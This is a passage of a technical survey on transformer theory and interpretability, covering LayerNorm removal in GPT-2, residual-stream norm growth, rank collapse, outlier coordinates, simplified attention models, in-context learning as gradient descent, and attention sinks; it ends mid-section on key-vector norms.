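$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h}{r}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the coordinates, $\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i(h_i-\mu)^2}$ their standard deviation and $r=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i h_i^2}$ their root mean square. The symbol $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear, and adding $\beta$ is a constant shift, so one can fold all three into the neighbouring linear layers without changing the model's outputs, leaving only the division by $\sigma$ or $r$.

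If a researcher records $\sigma$ for one particular input and treats it as a constant, the normalization layer becomes linear. Since the residual stream is a sum, the contributions of the blocks then add up. Applying this to the final normalization gives direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each head or MLP raised the logit of a given token.

Contributions computed with a frozen normalization scale add up correctly for the original run, but they can mispredict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a head writes $(3,0)$ to the stream, an MLP writes $(0,4)$, and the normalization layer scales the sum to unit length. The sum has norm 5, so the result is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the head contributes 0.6. Without the MLP, the norm is 3 and the head contributes 1.0, although its own output has not changed. Without the head, the result is $(0,1)$. The head's true effect was therefore $(0.6,\,-0.2)$,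 because it also reduced the MLP's contribution from 1 to 0.8. The frozen scale misses this reduction and gives $(0.6,\,0)$.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Removing the division from a trained model tests how much it matters. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the $\sigma$ of each token in GPT-2 small with a fixed average. Doing this in all layers at once broke the model irreparably. Its loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, stayed far above 20 or became undefined, when it is normally about 3. Replacing $\sigma$ in one LayerNorm at a time worked, with further training on about 500 million tokens in total. The best model reached a loss of 3.000 on web text, against 2.966 for a model that kept LayerNorm and had the same extra training. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim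 estimates that a difference of 0.05 is comparable to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) faded out all the chosen normalization layers together instead of one by one, and separately tested keeping the final normalization. The losses on web text were as follows.

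| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the final one removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm increases loss only slightly at every model size, though longer training did not close the gap. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase, 0.0087, in a model of GPT-2's size that uses sparsemax, a variant of softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. But average loss on ordinary web text does not reveal rare failures. On the Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but a handful of sequences raised its mean loss to 130.

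Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact but did not improve attribution patching. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution's estimate of an attention head's effect with the effect of subtracting the head's output just before the final normalization. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. Without LayerNorm it was zero, because the two calculations are then the same. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an activation came from a different prompt. It was no more accurate without LayerNorm, which interpretability researchers had blamed for its errors, so the errors probably come from the model's other non-linear parts.

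Heimersheim found that removing LayerNorm did little harm to performance, and took this as evidence that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The inference is weak, because a model that can learn to work without LayerNorm may still have been using it. GPT-2 Medium was using it through neurons in the last MLP that researchers call confidence neurons. These neurons shift all logits by nearly the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output. But they also lengthen the final vector, so the normalization divides everything by a larger number and the prediction becomes less confident. Baroni and colleagues fixed the three strongest such neurons at their average activation. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. In an analysis with a frozen scale, these neurons would have appeared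 to do almost nothing.

The final normalization also prevents training from reducing the loss by scaling up the last activation, since doubling that activation doesn't change the output. Without the normalization, doubling it lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. If two tokens have logits 1 and 0, for example, doubling the logits raises the first token's probability from 73% to 88%. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that training without the normalization pushes the norm up, and in their small models the logits grew rapidly unless they added a penalty. The final normalization therefore qualifies Jiang and colleagues' argument that training drives the log-odds up without limit. In a model that has it, once the activation points in the best direction, further growth has to come from the unembedding vectors or from $\gamma$.

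These results provide little evidence about other model families. The large models tested are all GPT-2 or close copies of it, and the only models with RMSNorm and rotary encoding had at most 30 million parameters. Baroni and colleagues also report that an early version of their procedure worked on GPT-2 small but failed on the larger sizes. The results don't show that RMSNorm could be removed from a Llama or Qwen model with a similar loss in performance.

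### How much the size really varies

Replacing $\sigma$ with one constant per layer is reasonable if the tokens in that layer have similar norms. The norms can differ between layers because each layer has its own constant. A theory that puts the whole computation on a single sphere makes a stronger assumption, because it also ignores how the residual stream's norm grows with depth.

Within a layer, it is mostly sound to assume that activations have a fixed size. High-dimensional vectors with roughly independent coordinates tend to have nearly equal norms, and Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found this pattern in models from several families. Guda also cites work in which changing an activation's direction did far more damage than an equally large change in its length. This is partly because the next block divides out the length before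 it processes the activation.

The first token is the main exception. In GPT-2 Medium, its norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. That is close to ten times the norm at other positions, so one average scale for all tokens would be badly wrong for the first. The jump is linked to attention sinks, the tendency of many heads to attend mostly to the first token. In the version without LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues measured norms of only 300 to 500.

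Very large values, which researchers call massive activations when they occur in single coordinates, can also distort measurements. In *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) looked for the directions in which activations vary least. In Qwen3.6-27B, with activations stored at 16-bit precision, the smallest variation was measured as exactly zero in every layer. These zeros were rounding errors caused by the large values, and they disappeared at 32-bit precision. When model families are compared at low precision, such an error could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

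Norms usually grow from layer to layer, but at very different rates in different models. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, roughly a fivefold increase. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives 11% per layer for GPT-2 small, 8% for Gemma-2-2B and 33% for Qwen3-8B over the layers it analysed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports growth by factors of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama over five layers. At each of those layers, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 5 to 20 times as large as in Llama. A steering vector of a given length would therefore be much smaller relative to the activations in Pythia than in Llama.

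Heimersheim and Turner guess that norms grow with depth because it is easier for a block to outweigh old information by writing something larger than to delete it. Deleting it requires subtracting a vector of the right size, which is hard to determine because the block receives only the normalized stream. Norms fall in some layers of some models from the research group EleutherAI, which is evidence against the general form of this guess. Growth also depends on how a model normalizes. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares ways of normalizing in models with 1.3 billion parameters. The usual arrangement ended with about 3.5 times the variance of one meant to limit growth, and the paper's own method had 94 times the variance of one of its baselines. It is therefore reasonable to expect norms to grow with depth in an unexamined model, but nobody can predict how fast.

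Some theories need much less than a fixed size. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, assume only that activations stay within some radius $r$ and that the model cannot distinguish values closer together than $\varepsilon$. A prompt of $m$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each can then lead to at most $(1+2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ different outputs. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^n$ texts of length $n$, so some texts are out of reach for every such prompt once

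$$n>\frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}\,m.$$

The radius appears only inside a logarithm, so an error about the norms would hardly affect the bound. If $2r/\varepsilon$ is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the bound rises by only a third. The bound is loose, but it was within a factor of 10 of what experiments found across architectures and sizes.

### Tokens on a sphere and the collapse of rank

A 2023 theory by Geshkovski and colleagues treats the tokens of a text as particles that move over a sphere from layer to layer, each attracted to the tokens it attends to. In simplified versions, the tokens gather in clusters and eventually at a single point.

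An example with two tokens shows why. Let $x$ and $y$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the query, key and value matrices all be the identity. Each token has a match score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the softmax gives a weight of $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$ to the token itself and 0.27 to the other. Attention replaces $x$ with $0.73x+0.27y$ and $y$ with $0.27x+0.73y$. After rescaling to unit length, the angle between them falls from 90° to about 50°, and further layers shrink it towards zero.

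In a real transformer, the attention output is added to the old vector through the skip connection, the path that carries the stream unchanged past each block. This gives $1.73x+0.27y$ for the first token, and the angle between the two tokens falls only to about 72°. The skip connection slows the clustering in this example but doesn't prevent it. The value matrix matters more, because if it is minus the identity, the two tokens point in opposite directions after a single layer. The prediction of clustering thus depends on matrices that are learned in a trained model but chosen by hand in the simplified theory.

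Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved a related theorem in 2021 for attention layers stacked without skip connections or MLPs. As Shirodkar and Narayanan summarize it, the activations lose rank doubly exponentially with depth, so the vectors at all positions approach the same vector. At a doubly exponential rate, each layer might, for example, cube the remaining difference, so that 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two.

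The components that the theorem leaves out change its conclusion. Skip connections preserve the differences between token embeddings unless later blocks cancel them. An MLP can enlarge a small difference between two positions, but it cannot separate identical vectors. Normalization alone can't separate them either, since equal vectors stay equal after rescaling.

Trained models do not collapse in the way the theorem describes. Shirodkar and Narayanan measured the smallest singular value of the residual stream, which reflects how much the activations vary in the direction where they vary least. They predicted that this value never falls below its value at the embedding, provided that the blocks don't cancel the stream in that direction. They tested seven trained language models and seven trained vision models. When the language models received only text, the prediction held in 12 of the 14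 models and failed in both versions of Gemma 4. Gemma 4 also accepts images, and the smaller version accepts audio too. When they included these inputs, the prediction held in the smaller version, leaving the larger one as the only exception. In that model, which has 31 billion parameters, the value at the output was about a twentieth of the value at the embedding.

The failures are more informative than the passes. Five of the architectures also passed with random weights, so a pass reveals little about what training does. The smallest singular value can also rise because the whole stream grows, even as the activations become relatively more concentrated in a few directions. Earlier studies that Meyer and colleagues cite found such concentration. The switch to other inputs for Gemma 4 came after the failure, so 13 of 14 is less impressive than if the inputs had been fixed beforehand. Gemma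 1, 2 and 3 all passed, so success within a family did not guarantee that the next release would pass. The drop occurs mainly in the MLPs, and nobody has explained it.

### Outlier coordinates and the symmetry argument

A symmetry of the transformer suggests that no single coordinate of the residual stream should be special. For any rotation $R$ of the space, the model computes the same function if every block writes $Rv$ instead of $v$ and undoes the rotation before reading the stream. RMSNorm preserves this symmetry once $\gamma$ is folded into the next matrix, because rotations preserve norms. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ but treats all coordinates alike.

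Real models still have outlier coordinates, with values far larger than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues (2023) counted values above 6 or below −6 and found that they were more common in later layers. They could study this in fairly small models, although earlier work had reported that outliers appear consistently only in models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more.

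A fixed cut-off can flag ordinary values as extreme when the residual stream grows. Normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 exceed 6 in absolute value about twice in a billion cases, but with a standard deviation of 3 they do so almost 5% of the time, even if no coordinate is special. Elhage and colleagues checked that their cut-off picked out only the extreme values in their models and that other cut-offs gave similar results. The cut-off of 6 would have to change in another family, where norms may be many times larger.

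The symmetry argument is correct about the architecture, but it implies only that a model without outliers could compute the same function. The starting weights and the optimizer also affect which of these equivalent models training finds. If one rotates the residual stream, the steps of plain gradient descent rotate with it. The steps of Adam, a common optimizer for language models, do not, because Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradients. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 10, gradient descent moves the second ten times as far, whereas Adam's first step moves both equally far. Adam's steps therefore depend on which axes one uses to describe the weights. Elhage and colleagues also considered LayerNorm and numerical rounding as causes of the outliers, but tentatively concluded that Adam was responsible.

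If they are right, outliers result from the training recipe. A model with the same architecture but an optimizer whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes should have none, and the difference could not be predicted from the architecture equations alone. Later work has also looked for special directions that aren't coordinate axes. Guda measured how activations vary relative to the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict, and found a similar organization around that direction in all 18 models tested, from six families. This direction changes with the prediction and doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so the symmetry argument doesn't rule it out.

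### A prediction from the algebra of LayerNorm

The direction that LayerNorm does single out leads to a prediction that needs no assumption about training. After the mean is gone, the coordinates of $(h-\mu)/\sigma$ always sum to zero. If $y$ is the layer's output and no $\gamma_i$ is zero, it follows that

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{y_i-\beta_i}{\gamma_i}=0$$

for every input. The output therefore never varies along the direction $(1/\gamma_1,\dots,1/\gamma_d)$, which anyone can compute from $\gamma$ without running the model. Shirodkar and Narayanan call it a dead direction: if one adds a multiple of it to the weights that read $y$, the result changes only by a constant. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, and they prove that it has no such direction that holds for all inputs.

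The test compared the predicted direction with the one in which the output of the final normalization varied least. The cosine between them was at least 0.9999 in all nine LayerNorm models and at most 0.10 in the five RMSNorm models. The match in LayerNorm models is more convincing because it held even in ViT-B/16, a vision model whose $\gamma$ is so uneven that the predicted direction is almost perpendicular to $(1,1,\dots,1)$.

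The agreement is near perfect because the prediction is a theorem about one layer's arithmetic. A mismatch would more likely come from a measurement error than from a surprising model, and Shirodkar and Narayanan recommend the comparison as a check on one's code. The theorem covers every model with LayerNorm, but it gives almost no information about what a model has learned. It also doesn't cover most of the recent language models, which use RMSNorm. Only two of the nine LayerNorm models process language, and both are Pythia models.

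The study's claim about learning is less well supported. At the input to an attention block in Pythia 70M, the mean squared activation was 2.40 along the predicted direction and 0.002 along another, and Shirodkar and Narayanan conclude that training created much deeper dead directions. But a mean square includes any constant offset as well as the variance. By their theorem, the variance along the predicted direction is zero, so the 2.40 presumably comes from the constant offset $\beta$. The comparison therefore does not show that the activations vary less along the other direction.

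The wider theory behind the study makes riskier predictions, which the 14-model test did not cover. They concern how quickly the model's sensitivity to its weights fades as the weights approach a dead direction, how these rates add up over a stack of layers, and how symmetries in the loss itself affect them. Testing them requires a controlled training run with an optimizer close to plain gradient descent, and Shirodkar and Narayanan note that the predicted rates do not carry over directly to Adam. They also did not test BatchNorm, GroupNorm or Dynamic Tanh, three alternatives to LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

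## Theory that replaces softmax attention with something simpler

Softmax is harder to simplify than normalization because raising one match score lowers every other attention weight for that position. Many proofs therefore replace it with linear or hard attention, which are easier to analyse. But each lets a head do things that softmax doesn't allow, so a result proved with either may fail in a real model.

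### Linear and hard attention

Linear attention uses the match scores directly as weights. The output of a head at position $t$ is

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s.$$

The weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

Hard attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. When several positions tie, some theorists give all the weight to the leftmost one and others split it equally among them. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), defines the argmax of a list as the set of all tied positions, and takes the lowest index only when a classifier has to give a single answer. The choice affects what a head can compute. If all scores tie over the tokens 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, splitting the weight equally gives the average, 0.6, which is the proportion of ones. Taking the leftmost token gives 1 regardless of the other four.

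Softmax comes close to each substitute under different conditions. When the best score is far above the others, nearly all the weight goes to it, as in hard attention. When all $n$ scores $z_s$ are close to zero and $\bar z$ is their mean, the weights are approximately

$$a_s\approx\frac{1+z_s-\bar z}{n},$$

which is linear in the scores. Theorems about hard attention are therefore a better guide to sharply focused heads, and theorems about linear attention to heads that spread their attention widely.

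Some recent models use a form of linear attention themselves. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it replaces softmax attention in 24 of 32 layers in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. A theory of softmax attention would not cover those layers.

### One layer as one step of gradient descent

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model does this by running a learning algorithm inside its forward pass.

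Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, and the task is to find a matrix $W$ with $y=Wx$. The squared error on the examples is $\frac12\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$. Starting from $W=0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $W=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. The prediction for the query is then

$$Wx_q=\eta\sum_i (x_i\cdot x_q)\,y_i.$$

This is linear attention with query $x_q$, keys $x_i$ and values $\eta y_i$. One layer can therefore make the same prediction as a linear model after one training step, without computing $W$ explicitly.

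For the examples $x=1,2$ with $y=2,4$, a query of 3 gives match scores of 3 and 6. With a step size of 0.2, linear attention outputs $0.2\,(3\cdot2+6\cdot4)=6$, the correct answer. (The step size would be 0.4 if the error were averaged over the examples, as von Oswald and colleagues define it.) Softmax turns the same scores into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the output is 3.9. No choice of scores can raise it above 4, because the output is always a weighted average of 2 and 4.

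Multiplying the average by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because different queries require different constants. For the query 3 the constant would have to be about 1.5. For the query 1, softmax gives 3.5 where the answer is 2, so it would have to be about 0.6. Two softmax heads can do better. If their scores are small and have opposite signs, subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels the constant part of the weights and leaves approximately linear attention with centred scores. The example therefore shows a limit on a single head, which may not apply to softmax transformers as a whole.

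Linear attention is also limited, because its step size is fixed in the weights. The step size of 0.2 works in the example above because it equals $1/(1^2+2^2)$. For the examples $x=1,3$ with $y=2,6$, the same layer outputs 12 for the query 3 instead of 6. More layers allow more steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched models with several linear-attention layers to the same number of gradient steps, and found that deeper models could improve on plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the error.

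To check whether training finds this solution, they also trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression tasks with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its error equalled that of one gradient step, and the linear models implied by the two were almost perfectly aligned. Weights halfway between the trained and hand-built ones performed equally well. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) prove in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that a single layer of linear attention cannot do better than one such step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis to several layers in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, where a matrix adjusts each step separately for each direction. The claim is therefore well supported for linear attention trained on linear regression.

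### The same claim about language models

Von Oswald and colleagues stated their hypothesis more broadly, for transformers trained on autoregressive tasks such as predicting the next token of a text. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in practice.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some weights make a transformer's in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger claim is that this equivalence holds in every pretrained transformer, for every well-defined task. The regression experiments support only the weaker claim, because their models trained only on sequences of examples from the kind of task later used to test them, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text.

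Some of their objections concern the hand-built weights. In a construction the size of LLaMA 7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This is weak evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues require only certain products of matrices to match their construction, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. A better objection is that the construction has to divide by the number of examples, and the weights fix that number even though prompts vary in length. Linear attention creates this difficulty, since softmax automatically divides by a sum over positions. In GPT-J, the ability to classify news articles from examples hardly changed over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing. An explanation that depends on one exact set of weights can't account for this.

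The order of the examples provides a direct test of whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders. Its predictions varied more with order when the examples were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, with either plain gradient descent or two common variants. This rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, but not every related algorithm. In a model with several layers and a causal mask, early examples can't attend to later ones, so even a layer-by-layer version of gradient descent could depend on order. Shen and colleagues also found that in-context learning and fine-tuning changed LLaMA's output probabilities in different ways, and concluded that the equivalence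 remained an open hypothesis.

### Gradient descent with softmax kept

More recent work no longer removes the softmax. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider classification, where each label $y_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ and the task is to find a vector $\theta$ such that $\theta\cdot x_i$ has the same sign as $y_i$. Let $z_i=y_ix_i$, and measure the error by the exponential loss $\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}$. Dividing the negative gradient of this loss by the loss itself gives

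$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}\,z_i}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\cdot z_j}}.$$

This is exactly softmax attention with the scores $-\theta\cdot z_i$ and the values $z_i$. The examples that $\theta$ currently classifies worst get the highest scores and therefore the most weight. The skip connection adds the result to $\theta$, which completes one step of normalized gradient descent. Softmax fits here because the algorithm uses both its exponentials and its denominator. Classification also makes the match easier because only the direction of $\theta$ matters, while regression needs an output of the right size.

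Zhang and Cao prove that a model with $L$ such layers reproduces the first $L$ steps exactly. They also prove that training can find such a layer, and that it learns normalized steps even when its training targets come from plain gradient descent. But these models are far from language models, because the input has a reserved slot for $\theta$ and depth comes from repeating a single layer trained on the result of a gradient step. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) makes a related proposal that softmax transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between examples with a more general similarity function.

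Transformers can carry out steps of gradient descent on examples in the prompt, and some learn to do so when researchers train them on suitable tasks. The algorithm depends on the type of attention and on the task. Transformers with linear attention take plain steps on regression tasks, while those with softmax attention take normalized steps on classification tasks. This gives researchers a mechanism to look for in a language model they haven't examined, but little reason to expect that the model uses it.

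### Restoring the assumptions one at a time

A theorist who has simplified attention can put the missing parts back and see whether the result survives. De Senneville and colleagues did this for a mechanism that may help models classify images from examples. They propose that attention compresses image vectors $x_i$ into much shorter vectors $z_i$ while keeping the similarities between them. With linear attention, one layer can perform the update

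$$z_i\leftarrow z_i+\eta\sum_j\left(x_j\cdot x_i-z_j\cdot z_i\right)z_j.$$

If two images are more similar than their compressed vectors, the update pulls the vectors together, and if they are less similar, it pushes them apart. Each layer is a step of gradient descent on this mismatch in similarity, and de Senneville and colleagues prove that the mismatch shrinks exponentially with depth once it is small. The proof assumes linear attention, no normalization and no causal mask.

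They then simulated 16 layers that compress nine vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 32, and restored each missing part separately.

| Restored part | Further adjustment | Effect on convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | None | Slower |
| Normalization of the compressed vectors | None | Negligible |
| Softmax | Values multiplied by 9, vectors centred at the start | Negligible |

The relative error in the similarities fell below $10^{-5}$ in every case. Softmax attention needed two adjustments. It averages over the nine examples, whereas linear attention adds them, so the values must be multiplied by 9. Centring removes the constant part of the weights in the small-score approximation, which would otherwise keep moving the vectors. A real model would have to learn equivalents of both adjustments.

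The simulations used a step size of 0.3, slightly beyond the theorem, which requires a step size below 0.25 for vectors of unit length. But they tested softmax under easy conditions, because the random starting vectors were nearly orthogonal. The match scores were therefore small at first, mostly below 0.4, where softmax is close to linear. The simulations also didn't combine the three restored parts, and the weights were set by hand.

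De Senneville and colleagues looked for evidence in Ministral 3, a trained vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They picked the 2% of heads whose weights best fitted the theory and stopped those heads from attending between images. After this change, the ten most useful dimensions of the image representation no longer classified images any better than they had at the model's input. The researchers treat this as a hint that the model contains a similar circuit, but say they haven't identified the theoretical circuit itself.

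In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) studies when weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, makes a small transformer learn a rule instead of memorizing its training examples. The proofs are for a model that replaces softmax with a linear product. In this model, the speed of memorization doesn't depend on the scale $\gamma$ of the starting weights, while the speed of learning the rule is proportional to $\gamma^2$. Weight decay should therefore help most in a window between the two. Ali argues, but doesn't prove, that these speeds don't depend on the choice of nonlinearity, and acknowledges that softmax breaks a factorization that the proof uses.

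Small softmax transformers do show such a window. With weight decay in a middle quarter of training only, accuracy on new combinations was 0.74–0.93, compared with 0.15 when it was confined to the first quarter. This shows that the phenomenon doesn't require linear attention, but not that the linear theory explains it. The numerical agreement is also weaker than the paper suggests. Ali reports a predicted end of the window between 12,000 and 15,000 steps, close to the observed one. The formula for it is

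$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\eta\,\gamma^2\,c_r\,\sigma_e},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ a tolerance below one half, $c_r$ a constant and $\sigma_e$ a property of the embeddings that is at most 1. With the paper's own values $\eta=0.003$, $\gamma=0.8$ and $c_r=1/64$, the result is more than 23,000 steps, which is later than the end of the 20,000-step run. Training the same small models with linear attention and then with softmax would test the explanation more directly.

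### What transformers with hard attention can compute

Hard attention is common in theorems about which problems a transformer can solve. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proves that no transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers can tell whether the number of ones is even or odd for inputs of every length. The proof fixes a small part of the input so that every head attends only to fixed positions. The output then does not depend on the remaining bits, although the correct answer depends on all of them.

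Other assumptions lead to very different conclusions, which don't contradict each other because they apply to different kinds of transformer. If tied positions share the weight, a head can compute the proportion of ones, as in the example above, and the proof no longer applies. Pérez, Barceló and Marinković showed in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021) that a transformer with hard attention, unlimited precision and unlimited intermediate steps can carry out any computation that a computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), limited precision to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and allowed no intermediate steps. Such transformers can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve. These circuits can count but probably can't evaluate arbitrary logical formulas.

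Suppose that all match scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. Softmax can then give a single token among $n$ a weight of at most about $e^{2B}/n$. For $B=5$, one token among 22,000 can still get half of the attention, but one among a million can get only about 2%. For softmax to keep approximating hard attention, the range of the scores would have to grow with the logarithm of the length. Hard attention is therefore a reasonable idealization only up to some length.

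A low weight on a token limits what any later computation can do with it. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, prove this for one attention head followed by an MLP. Take two inputs that differ in a single token, and let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be the weights on that token. The two attention outputs differ by at most $(\alpha+\alpha')\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between the token's value and the weighted average of the others. If the MLP can magnify differences by a factor of at most $M$, it can separate its two outputs by a margin $c$ only if

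$$\alpha+\alpha'\ \ge\ \frac{c}{M\Delta}.$$

The proof covers softmax without simplifying it to hard attention, as well as any other rule that scores each token separately and then scales the scores to sum to one. It is therefore more likely to apply to a new design than a proof that depends on one formula. In an experiment on addition modulo 113, accuracy on new examples stayed at chance when the researchers forced the head to attend to irrelevant tokens, even though they kept the size of the MLP's weights in a favourable range. But the theorem covers only a single head in a single layer. Its converse, that enough attention leads to correct answers, requires a further assumption about training.

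With bounded scores, the attention weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so flipping one bit of a long input hardly changes the output, even though the flip changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak built a softmax transformer that always answers this odd-or-even question correctly, but its confidence falls with length unless it includes layer normalization, which can magnify tiny differences.

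Finite precision sets another limit. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, stores only eight significant binary digits. If 300 of 1,000 tokens are ones and the rest are zeros, the average is 0.300, and with 301 ones it is 0.301. Both round to the same number, so the difference between an even and an odd count is lost.

An impossibility theorem applies to every trained model that meets its assumptions, but proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues studied what training finds in *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025), using tasks that require a model to copy text or to retrieve the token just before or just after a given one. They used a theory of which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones. Pretrained models were better at retrieving the following token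 than the preceding one. Fine-tuning removed this difference where the theory guarantees success on longer inputs, but pretraining didn't overcome the theoretical limits elsewhere. The researchers traced the difference to induction circuits, which retrieve the following token and were stronger than the circuits for retrieving the preceding one. The theory therefore helped predict what fine-tuning could teach the models, but not which of two equally learnable skills would be stronger after pretraining.

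### Attention sinks

Because softmax weights must sum to one, a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. That would explain why the first token is so often an attention sink. Every later position can attend to it, and if its value vector is small, a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. With 1,000 positions, a score 10 above all the others gives the first token 96% of the weight.

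Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, reports that in one head of LLaMA 3.2 1B, the first token's score was on average 6.1 above the mean score of its row, which corresponds to a weight about 450 times the geometric mean of the weights. A token's score with itself was only 1.5 above the mean.

The account predicts that sinks should disappear if a head has another way to contribute nothing. Qiu and colleagues provided one in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. The first token received 46.7% of attention on average in the ordinary model and 4.8% in the gated one. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues removed the constraint itself by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function that sets each weight independently.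 Sinks did not form in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

The gated models' attention weights still sum to one, so that constraint alone doesn't produce sinks. It produces them when the head has no other way to switch itself off. A gate also changes training in other respects, so a useful further test would be a gate that can't fall below one half, which should bring sinks back if this account is right. For a new model family, the design is therefore a better guide than whether earlier families had sinks. Sinks are likely with plain softmax and much less likely with output gates.

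### Key norms in 16 models

Lee also looked for regularities that hold across models, and separated those that follow from the algebra of attention from those that don't. The study made 400 measurements, testing 16 models on five texts at five context lengths. The models have 124 million to 7 billion parameters and come from seven families: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen, LLaMA, Phi-2 and Mistral.

The algebraic results concern the match scores with each row's mean subtracted. This centring loses no information about attention, because softmax gives the same weights when a constant is added to every score in a row. The centred scores in each row sum to zero, as any list of numbers does once its mean is subtracted. Lee also shows that the matrix of centred scores has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}+1$, because queries and keys have only $d_{\text{head}}$ coordinates. The bound can be tightened to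 $d_{\text{head}}$, since centring multiplies the score matrix by a fixed matrix, which can't raise its rank. One identity derived from the zero sums held to six decimal places in all 400 measurements, but every model must satisfy it, so the agreement confirms only that the code is correct.

The main empirical finding concerns the lengths of the key vectors. For a text of $n$ tokens, Lee defines

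$$\mu_K=n\,\frac{\max_j\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j\lVert k_j\rVert^2}.$$

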